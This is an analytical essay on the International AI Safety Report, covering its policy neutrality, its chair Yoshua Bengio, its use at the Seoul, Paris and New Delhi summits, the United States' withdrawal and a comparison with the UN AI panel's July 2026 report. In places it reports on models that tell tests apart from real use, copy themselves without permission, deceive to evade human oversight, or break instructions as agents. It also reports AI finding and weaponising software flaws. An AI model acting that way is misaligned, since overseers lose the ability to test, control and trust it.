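No third Key Update or new full edition seems to have appeared or been publicly announced by early October 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the November 2025 update as the second of two when it revised its page on 1 June 2026. In September, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered a presentation of the 2026 edition at Daystar University as news, in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*.

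The updates may not have ended. The first came out 259 days after the January 2025 edition, and the same interval after the 2026 edition, published on 3 February, would end on 20 October. But by the team's own reasoning, the gap is already a problem. The evidence in the current edition is at least ten months old, and the edition predates the breach at Hugging Face. Bengio has commented on the breach as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on it in September.

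## A report without recommendations and a chair with public views

Bengio comments on AI policy in interviews and at conferences, but the report he chairs may not advise any government. The governments that commissioned the report set that rule, and Bengio wrote in his 2024 post on the interim report that it made no recommendations "as requested". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* adds that policymakers must choose for themselves how to balance the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.

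### Describing an option without advising it

The ban on recommendations is hardest to keep in the chapter on risk management, because it covers what companies and governments can do. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues called their discussion of risk management practices descriptive and said policy recommendations were outside its scope.

A red line is a boundary that nobody should cross, expressed as a capability, an impact or a type of use. In a three-sentence entry, Bengio and colleagues noted that the idea appears in public statements and legal prohibitions, and that researchers have pointed out how hard it is to agree on such lines and enforce them. For instance, a government might prohibit the release of any model that can copy itself onto other computers without permission. Enforcing the ban would require a reliable test for that ability, and some models can already distinguish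 tests from real use. The entry does not discuss such cases or take a position on whether a government should draw a red line or where.

The passage on if-then commitments is longer. In such a commitment, a developer promises in advance to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain capability. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a developer finds that its model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, so it adds stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. The extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 were responses of this kind.

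They then described the policies' weaknesses. Companies promise different responses to similar dangers. Meta's policy is to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level, while Amazon's is to withhold the model from the public until it has suitable safeguards. The policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. There are no standardised external audits, and companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the policies' effectiveness is uncertain.

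The paragraph does not settle whether governments should make audits compulsory. A minister who favours regulation could infer from it that they should, while another could infer that the policies are too new to judge and that a law should wait.

Bengio and colleagues treated international coordination in the same way. Without it, companies can move to countries with looser rules, and incompatible national standards can split markets. But coordination also limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation, and can require long negotiations between countries that want different things. They left open whether, where and how countries need to coordinate.

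This style is fair to each option but does little to help readers compare them. A minister learns that red lines are hard to enforce, but not whether that problem is worse than the lack of audits for voluntary commitments. Sometimes the evidence for a comparison does not exist. For example, Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to assess in detail how the new laws in California and South Korea would affect risks.

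### What neutrality protects

The argument for neutrality is that more governments can agree on a finding alone than on a finding tied to a policy. Suppose that 28 of 30 governments accept a finding about biological weapons, but only 15 of them accept a rule that would follow from it. At most 15 could fully support a document that contains both, while all 28 could support one that contains only the finding.

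The 2026 edition also describes rival approaches to regulation neutrally, including the EU's AI Act, California's law on transparency and China's voluntary safety framework. A government that dislikes the European law has little reason to object to a description of it. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, told Silicon Republic in 2025 that the scientists set out the risks and policymakers use that as a guide when deciding which rules to apply. Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, also presented the lack of recommendations in the UN panel's first report as protection for that panel.

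The disclaimer in the 2026 edition extends this protection to the advisers. It states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The Second Key Update of November 2025 used the same wording. The disclaimer helps nominees who are civil servants, because an official whose government opposes regulation can correct a passage about it without appearing to support regulation.

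But technical feedback can have political effects. For example, a nominee could make the technical comment that the evidence on loss of control is too thin to fill eight pages, and if Bengio agreed, the section would shrink. The same disclaimer also describes the panel's role broadly, as advising the chair on the report's content.

The argument for neutrality is inferred from how governments usually behave, since no government is known to have accepted a finding because it came without a recommendation.

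### Readers who find recommendations anyway

Some readers turned the 2026 edition's descriptions into advice within days. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) did so in a summary for people who work on sustainable development, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article about a seminar in Washington.

| Subject | What Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 | How others reported it |
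|---|---|---|
| Several safeguards at once | Layering "offers more robust risk management" | IISD: the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" |
| Resilience to AI-related harm | Measures "include strengthening critical infrastructure" | IISD: the report "calls for strengthening critical infrastructure" |
| International coordination | It has benefits and costs, and the need for it is an open question | Xu: an "urgent need" for more of it is a central theme of the report and the seminar |

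IISD's mistake is understandable because almost everyone wants more robust risk management, so a statement that layering provides it sounds like advice to use layers. The heading in the executive summary also mentions the benefit without any drawbacks. Readers have to go to the chapter to learn that layered defences mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as job losses.

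The change in the China Daily article is larger, because not all governments want more coordination. Xu reported that the edition makes no specific policy recommendations, but left out the drawbacks of coordination that Bengio and colleagues had listed. The article also highlighted China's safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. When a report lists options without ranking them, readers can promote the ones they already like.

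A foreword to the edition also endorses one of the report's options. On page 8, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the report highlights "practical approaches", among them if-then commitments, to reduce serious failures.

Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, noted near the start of its post that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it also said that the report "points to the value" of layered safeguards.

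### Praise without action

Because the report contains no recommendations, a government can welcome it and do nothing without being accused of ignoring its advice. If the writers had recommended compulsory audits, journalists could check a year later which governments had introduced them.

Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the report, spoke on a panel at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February. According to Digital Watch's summary and transcript of the panel, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), she defended the decision not to prescribe policy but called for stronger political will to act on the findings.

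The 2025 edition concluded that the best available techniques for managing risk often have serious limitations, and that none offers the quantitative estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. Roel Dobbe, the system safety researcher who criticised the edition, went further than a report without recommendations could. He wrote that this conclusion should alarm policymakers, and he called for a different approach to analysing and managing risk.

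Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 edition, defended the lack of recommendations at the Washington seminar. According to Xu, he argued that policymakers should prioritise understanding the situation better, wherever they stand on particular policies. This argument is reasonable when officials do not understand the technology, but a government that wants to delay can also use it, because there is always more to understand.

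In New Delhi, according to Digital Watch, Bengio suggested a compromise in which scientists would set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would be an optional step between the science and the decisions. For red lines, scientists might estimate how often inspectors would miss a violation and how many harmless models they would block by mistake. A government would find it harder to praise such a document and do nothing more, since people would ask which option it preferred.

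The proposal would be difficult to carry out because, for many policies, nobody has the evidence to predict the consequences. Whoever draws up the options also decides which ones ministers see, so a government could fight over that list as hard as over a recommendation.

### The choice of risks

The report's list of risks raises the same problem. The writers can stay neutral on what to do about biological weapons, but by giving the topic seven pages and privacy no section, they have influenced what ministers will discuss. Dobbe and Ali Knott both asked how the team chose the risks for the 2025 edition, and the 2026 cuts made the question more pressing.

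The fullest version of this criticism is about a different body, the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked why the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and said much less about the harms of existing systems. They observed that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. Without doubting those members' integrity, they objected that readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel.

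The same complaint applies to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's stated reasons for narrowing the report's scope in 2026 do not explain how the team ranked the candidates.

Bengio and colleagues similarly noted that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on a few kinds of risk and so put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Their own edition of the report covers such images but has no section on surveillance.

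Any choice of which risks to cover reflects a judgement about priorities, and even a report on every harm would imply that no harm deserves priority. Governments made part of that choice at Bletchley, before Bengio had any powers, when they asked for a report on frontier AI. The report is therefore much more neutral about how to respond to risks than about which risks to study.

### Bengio's public positions

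Bengio has argued in his own writing that people do not take extreme risks from AI seriously enough. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the 2026 edition lists it among his affiliations, alongside his university and Mila. He has no need to sell AI models, but LawZero may find it easier to attract donors and staff if people believe the danger is serious.

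In his interview with Transformer for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio tried to separate his roles as chair and AI researcher. Speaking as a researcher, he argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. He said that each country wants the others to follow rules, and compared this to managing nuclear risks. He also said, again as a researcher, that he did not know whether anyone would solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, before AI transforms society.

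Other remarks in the interview came without that label. Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Transformer used a version of that line as its headline, directly above a sentence about the new edition. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he closed his presentation of the report in New Delhi with advice that few people would disagree with, saying that "we must" accept the uncertainty and prepare for all plausible scenarios.

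The passage on international coordination would probably look different if Bengio's opinions had determined the text. He wants an agreement, but the edition gives as much space to the costs of coordination as to the benefits. Its main finding on loss of control is that current systems lack the capabilities needed for it, although Bengio worries about catastrophe. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views.

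The report's scope fits the chair's opinions more closely, since the sections he dropped in 2026 all covered non-catastrophic risks. But they included the section on market concentration, even though he worries about AI monopolies.

Anyone who knows enough to chair the report has probably formed a view on these risks, and a chair who thought them negligible would be no more impartial. But even if Bengio is scrupulous, a minister who dislikes a finding can quote one of his interviews and dismiss the report as advocacy. This problem is worse under rules that give one person the final say over the wording.

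### Interests and reviewers

Under paragraph 7 of the February 2024 principles published by the UK government, reports should be transparent about their contributors' interests, a safeguard that could help. The 2026 edition names its contributors and gives the affiliations of its writers and senior advisers, but its front matter contains no declarations of interests. Bengio's work with LawZero appears as an affiliation, but a list of affiliations would not show shares in an AI company, consulting fees or research grants.

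According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency lets the public search its experts' declarations of interest, while the IPCC collects confidential ones that a standing committee reviews. They recommended itemised public declarations for the UN panel, along with rules for when a member must step aside. The AI report could adopt these measures without changing its chair or scope.

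Outside reviewers are another check, though they have their own interests. The 2026 edition's chapter on risk management lists the safety policies of twelve developers, and eight of those developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also reviewed the draft. The published passage is still unflattering to them, but outsiders can't tell whether an earlier version was harsher without seeing the drafts.

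The UK Government denied that industry had influenced the 2025 edition. On the same web page, it praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders and civil society and said the chair and writers had included feedback where needed, which is compatible with the denial only if "influence" means control.

### Sceptics in the writing group

The people who draft the report may be its strongest safeguard against one-sidedness. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Arvind Narayanan, led the section on open models in the 2025 edition. Interviewed for *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), he criticised a shift from evidence-based safety towards speculation about existential risk. He also warned that if governments disavow safety altogether, companies will take more risks with their products.

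In his section, Kapoor argued for assessing models by their marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds to what existing technology already allows. He cited a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that a language model could help malicious people create a biological weapon. He said that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia, so the model had added little.

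The test guards against exaggeration, but its result depends on the baseline. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk has grown by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention marginal risk as one way companies describe the risk they will tolerate.

Kapoor is one of that edition's 33 named writers. The others include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and two researchers from Forethought, which studies the effects of very powerful AI. Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are again among the 24 senior advisers. A writer who leads a section can shape it more than an adviser who comments on it. Bengio appointed all of them, so the presence of sceptics is partly evidence of his restraint.

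Contributors have said little in public about how they settled disagreements. Kapoor told Ali that the report drew on experts with "wildly different opinions", and that setting out their disagreements is useful because it shows where research is needed. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that much of the disagreement in the 2025 edition was about how far and how fast risks might develop. Some experts thought people could lose control of AI fairly soon, and others thought it could be decades away. Both accounts suggest that the team often reported disagreements instead of resolving them. Neither man described a case where the chair had to overrule someone.

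The report has also become vaguer about disagreement among its contributors. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that contributors disagreed on questions "minor and major", but in 2026 they wrote only that contributors "differ on some points". The narrower scope may have left less to argue about, or the writers may have chosen a milder phrase. Tucker and colleagues urged the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback. If the report's writers did the same, outsiders could see which objections from Kapoor, Hinton or the companies had changed the text.

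## How governments used the report, and the absence of the United States in 2026

Governments have held three AI summits since Bletchley, and Bengio's team published a full or interim edition shortly before each one. Ministers and leaders mentioned the report in the official Seoul texts, but not in the main statements from Paris or New Delhi. The United States signed the Seoul texts and still had a nominee on the panel in July 2025, but it declined to back the 2026 edition.

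### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three texts, collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short declaration and an annex on 21 May, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement the next day. The United States signed all three texts, but China signed none, although it had a nominee on the report's panel.

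The annex contains the strongest promise about the report in any of the summit texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders affirmed their intention to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate" leaves each government free to decide when to use the assessments in this way.

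The ministers were more reserved. They "noted" the interim report, a diplomatic term that does not commit them to agreeing with it, and looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit.

The ministers said more about the risks themselves. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement does not mention cyberattacks, the third catastrophic risk. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

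The interim report probably had little influence on this passage. The British government published it only five days before the ministers met, and officials usually start drafting such statements much earlier. The Bletchley summit is a more likely common source, since the governments there had already singled out biotechnology and problems of control.

The agenda had also begun to widen. The "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley was followed by the "AI Seoul Summit", where leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety.

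### Paris, February 2025

In a UK government press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the French minister Clara Chappaz praised the new edition and wanted the work to continue in the long term. According to the UK government, the report was on the programme of the French government's AI Action Summit in Paris less than two weeks later.

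The summit's statement does not mention the report. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories, sets out priorities such as wider access to AI, sustainable growth and better international coordination. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the only AI risk they explicitly named was to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose, although officials may have continued that work elsewhere.

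The omission is surprising because the January 2025 edition suited the Paris agenda better than any other edition did. The signatories discussed jobs, energy use, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries, and the edition had a section relevant to each. If covering more subjects makes a report more useful to governments, Paris was a good opportunity to see that effect. The edition's breadth may have helped in conversations between officials, but the signed text has no sentence about the report.

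Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025), even though the UK government had commissioned the report that was meant to inform the summit.

US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. An opinion piece in The Straits Times said the French had set the overall tone, but mainly blamed American pressure for pushing discussion of risk and safety into side meetings. If the French hosts did play down safety to win American support, it did not work, because the United States still did not sign.

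### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) contrasted the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's interest in development and practical uses.

The declaration reflects that interest. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In the closest passage, on "secure and trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not mention the report, which Bengio and his team had published about two weeks earlier.

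The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, which already had no reference to the report, so nobody removed one in the final days of negotiation. An earlier draft might have included one.

The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 endorsers, so a few probably joined later. The embassy's list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. It also includes all but two (Nigeria and Türkiye) of the 29 countries with a nominee on the report's 2026 panel, so almost every government that backed the report also endorsed a declaration that leaves it out.

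| | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| **United States** | Signed | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| **China** | Did not sign | Signed | Endorsed |
| **Mention of the report** | Ministers noted the interim edition | None | None |
| **Catastrophic risks** | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None | None |

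Of the four summit texts, only the Bletchley Declaration both refers to catastrophic harm and has the support of the United States and China. The pattern since then is consistent with wording being weakened to gain supporters, since the text with the most supporters contains the least about danger. But the number of countries cannot be the whole explanation, because the hosts chose the themes and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris.

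### What the change of agenda can prove

The report moved away from subjects that the summits were taking up. After the Paris summit, where governments had discussed energy use and market concentration, Bengio dropped the sections on both. He also dropped the section on the gap between countries in AI research, a few months before a summit whose host cared a great deal about access to computing power. These cuts suggest that his team did not take its subjects from the next summit's agenda.

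This is good evidence that the hosts' priorities did not dictate the report's contents. It is weaker evidence about which of the report's rules prevented this, because the 2023 commission and the secretariat's host also favoured frontier risks.

The comparison is also between two kinds of document. Governments use a declaration to record what they are willing to promise one another, so they have little reason to describe in it how a novice might obtain a pathogen. They may also have decided that the report was covering the risks and that their ministers should spend the summits on something else. However, Lawfare described a similar retreat from safety outside these summits, at the G7, where governments had scaled back their safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity.

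Governments may have respected the report's independence only because nothing depended on the text. They have little reason to dispute a sentence about loss of control if ministers can omit the whole report from their declaration. On this view, the chair's largely unchallenged powers might not hold up if a treaty or law relied on the findings. The American decision in 2026 is some evidence against this explanation, since a government would have little reason to withdraw its name from a report it considered irrelevant.

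### How the United States left

The United States was involved from the beginning. Its first nominee to the panel was Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Department of Commerce, as The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* reported in 2024. In January 2025 the UK government listed the United States, France and China among the more than thirty countries that had mandated the report.

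The Trump administration took office nine days before that edition came out, so the support came largely from the previous administration. But the new administration did not leave at once. The British government's list of the report's panel members still included an American nominee, Abby Warren of the Commerce Department, when it was updated on 4 July 2025, almost five months after the United States refused to sign in Paris.

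By February 2026, the United States was no longer on the panel. The edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists 29 panel countries, and only the United States is missing from the thirty on the July list. Australia and the Philippines, whose seats were vacant in July, are included. When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

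The word "sign" is puzzling, because the published rules never required panel members to sign or approve anything. The United States probably refused to be listed in the report as a supporter. It could have objected more mildly with a printed dissent like Ireland's. Readers would then know which findings Washington disputed, which they can't learn from its withdrawal.

The American government has not given a public reason for its absence. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment at the time. It is unclear from Bengio's account whether the officials objected to a passage, the whole subject, or international reports in general.

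One possible explanation for the absence is a general retreat from international bodies. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But two weeks after the report came out, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it was still willing to support some multilateral texts on AI. The declaration consists of voluntary measures and does not discuss risk.

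Opposition to regulation is another possible reason for the US absence, and Vance's remarks in Paris make it plausible. If that was the reason, the report's policy neutrality did not prevent the break, but it may have delayed it, since the Trump administration kept its seat on the panel until at least July 2025.

There is no public sign that the United States has returned. It took part in the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, but only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke there, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The next edition's panel list would be the first place to look for a change.

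### Whether the report survived the loss

The departure of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, tested the rules much more than Ireland's dissent did in 2024. Bengio's team still published the 2026 edition on time, with its sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and no other country left.

Because the report did not need line-by-line approval from governments, the United States could remove its own name but could not block the summary for policymakers. This is the best evidence so far that withholding approval power from governments protected the text.

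The threat of a departure can still change a text beforehand. Losing the United States might hurt the chair as much as a joint dissent by twenty nominees, which was enough in the earlier numerical example to make him soften the passage on loss of control. The published edition does not show whether he refused to soften it, whether American officials never asked for a particular change, or whether they obtained a few and left anyway. They did comment on drafts, so the text may include some of their suggestions even though the United States does not support it.

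The argument that the report lost much of its use starts with which governments can act on it. The Kenyan or Chilean government can read about the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has little power over either company. The American government has a great deal of power over both, but it now has no nominee on the panel, so nobody has the job of sharing the findings in Washington.

A shared account of the evidence is also most valuable when rivals negotiate. Suppose American and Chinese officials were discussing limits on models that can help make biological weapons. If both governments had backed the same report, the officials could start from its findings and argue about the limits. With China on the panel but not the United States, the Americans could dismiss the report because their government had declined to support it, and the two sides would have to argue about the evidence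 first.

The loss of American backing in February 2026 was more symbolic than practical. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but was free to ignore it, and its conduct in Paris gives no sign that the findings had changed its policy.

Much of the American contribution also continued without the government. Nine of the 33 named writers of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues work at American universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Princeton, and several American companies reviewed the draft. The report relies on published research and company disclosures, which do not go through the Department of Commerce. The US government could do more damage to the report by discouraging companies from publishing their safety tests than by giving up a seat on the panel.

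The American exit shows that the report's design can protect the text from a powerful government but cannot make that government read it. Judging by the Paris and New Delhi summits, this problem seems to have begun before the United States left and to affect countries that stayed.

### What other governments did

China continued to take part. Its nominee from the first panel, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still listed in July 2025, and China is among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Over the same period it signed some summit declarations but not others, which suggests that Beijing treated the report and the declarations as separate matters. Joining a panel that gives technical comments also commits a government to little.

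The 2026 edition has no section on inclusion or on access to computing power and data, but the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw raised both in his foreword, which required no change to the scientists' text. If governments had had to approve the summary line by line, a government with the same priorities would have had reason to push to add them there.

Vaishnaw also took the risks more seriously in his foreword than his government did as host of the summit. He called the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature", wrote that the gaps had to be addressed alongside innovation, and mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of this is in the New Delhi Declaration. Evidently he could endorse a scientific report in terms that he could not, or did not want to, negotiate with more than eighty other governments.

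The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote the other governmental foreword, which is mainly about prosperity. He presented a shared understanding of AI as a way to build trust and so encourage adoption. He mentioned no particular risk, although the report is about risks and his government pays for staff who help produce it.

The Australian government did a little more than praise the report. Its web page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues summarises the possible paths of AI progress to 2030, then says these paths highlight a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. This is a mild recommendation, and the report's rules leave such decisions to governments. The page does not commit Australia to a particular measure.

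The report's use in laws and regulation is harder to judge than its use at summits. The best evidence would be a law or a regulator's guidance that relied on one of its findings, such as a testing requirement justified by the evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Even that would miss officials who changed their minds after reading the report but never cited it. The leaders at Seoul promised this kind of use when they wrote of guiding and aligning their policies, but the later summit texts do not record whether anyone kept the promise.

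### Who pays for the report and where it might go

The British government supports the report through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its AI Security Institute still housed the secretariat in February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition is Crown property, and anyone may reuse it under an open licence. The British announcements describe this support but give no amount for it.

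The UK has promised to run the secretariat until countries agree on an international home for it, but has set no deadline. In January 2025 the UK government expected the choice to draw on discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of national AI safety institutes. It has since taken one small step back from the series by withdrawing its own page for the 2025 edition and sending readers to a separate website.

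Three possible hosts were proposed in August 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called one of them, the network of safety institutes, the logical successor to the British-led effort. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety". The United Kingdom now coordinates the network, so moving the report there would change its host more in name than in practice.

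The OECD has since joined the panel, and the 2026 edition uses its research to present scenarios for AI progress. But the United States belongs to the OECD, which normally decides by consensus. If OECD members had to approve the report's budget or chair, the American government could regain influence it gave up when it left the panel. The International Science Council, the third candidate, would give governments less influence over the report.

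A new host could therefore undo some of the protection that the chair's powers provide. The February 2024 rules do not stop whoever pays for the secretariat from ending the project or choosing another chair. The United Kingdom now holds most of that power and has used it to keep the report going, even when it would not sign the Paris statement. If a future British government had other priorities, 28 other countries would have to find the money or let the series end.

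No permanent host for the report seems to have been announced by early October 2026. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. Bengio's advisers began planning the 2026 edition a year before it appeared, so preparations for an edition in time for Geneva would already need to be under way. The British secretariat will therefore probably have to run that edition too.

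## A comparison: the UN scientific panel's broader report of July 2026

On 1 July 2026, five months after Bengio and his team shortened their list of risks, a United Nations panel published a much broader assessment of AI that also covers harvests, schools and minority languages. If it treats biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as firmly as the International AI Safety Report does, the Safety Report may not have needed its narrow scope to keep attention on those risks.

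### Forty members and two co-chairs

The General Assembly asked the panel to assess the opportunities of non-military AI as well as its risks and impacts. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and no nationality has more than two seats. Two members are American, although the US government had declined to back Bengio's report that month.

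On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The UN describes their role as facilitating the panel and does not say they have final authority over the text. Governments approved the list of authors, but neither they nor the UN approves the findings.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) divides its findings into seven domains:

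- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Most of the material on catastrophic risks is in a section on AI agents and in the later domain on security, which also covers water consumption and electronic waste.

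The panel covered many more subjects than Bengio's team, but a similar kind of AI. It called general-purpose systems its "main topic" and discussed narrow AI mostly to describe benefits, such as screening for eye disease in India. The comparison is therefore useful for testing whether covering many subjects leaves less room for catastrophic risks. It is much less useful for judging the restriction to general-purpose AI, which the two reports largely share.

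### The three risks side by side

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 7 pages. Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices. | About a quarter of a page. AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood. |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages. Criminals and state-linked groups use AI, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. | About two pages. AI finds flaws that people missed for decades, and the same ability serves attackers and defenders. |
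| Loss of control | 8 pages. Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and experts disagree about the future. | Just over one page. The risk grows as systems gain autonomy, and current oversight is inadequate. |

Together, the three risks fill about three and a half of the UN report's 46 pages before the references, or 8%. In the February edition of the International AI Safety Report, they fill 22 of 156 pages, or 14%. The UN figures are estimates from a rough word count, because the panel spread its remarks over several chapters.

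The interim report of May 2024 may be a fairer comparison because, like the UN report, it was a hurried first attempt covering many subjects. About six of its 90 pages, or 7%, covered the three risks. The UN figure is slightly inflated because it includes stray sentences, while the other two figures count only whole sections.

### Biological weapons

The panel wrote very little about biological weapons. It included "biotechnology" in a list of fields where people could misuse AI, and it mentioned in one sentence of a box on cybersecurity that AI could help private actors spread biological threats.

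The main passage is on page 45, among the subjects on which the United Nations panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. The panel wrote that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It attributed this to studies but cited none, and added that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The passage's heading mentions chemical technologies, but the text does not discuss them.

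In February, Bengio and colleagues had presented much more evidence. They described a trial in which people using models without safeguards did substantially better than people with only internet access on harmless tasks that stood in for the work of acquiring a biological weapon. They noted that earlier trials had found small effects or none, but those trials had few participants and quickly became outdated as models improved. In a survey they cited, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They left open whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with expertise more efficient.

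The panel's claim about expertise is at least as firm as anything in those seven pages. But the UN report does not explain how AI lowers the threshold or identify the safeguards developers have added against biological misuse.

The panel's mandate explains some of this. The General Assembly had excluded military subjects, so the panel also set aside biological and chemical misuse where it concerns the military domain. That exclusion would cover a state weapons programme but not misuse by novices, which is the main worry in the February edition.

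### Cyberattacks

Of the three risks, the panel gives the most detailed evidence on cyberattacks. A box in the report describes how, in April 2026, developers began using new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws in widely used software. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More worryingly, a model turned publicly known flaws in Linux into reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

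Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The United Nations panel called this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures the increase was at least 1,300%. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

These results came too late for Bengio's team to use. The panel's text is more alarming than the February edition mostly because the models had improved. But the two reports agree that the main uncertainty is the balance between attack and defence, which the panel expected to depend partly on how quickly defenders adopt AI, especially those who protect critical infrastructure.

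### Loss of control

The two reports differ most on loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues repeated their finding that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. They wrote that AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. They also noted that experts still disagree about whether a loss of control could lead to human extinction.

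The United Nations panel left out the reassurance about current systems. It wrote that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as systems are given more agency, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. In the executive summary, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It was also concerned about a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which may make it harder for people to control systems that might eventually outsmart them.

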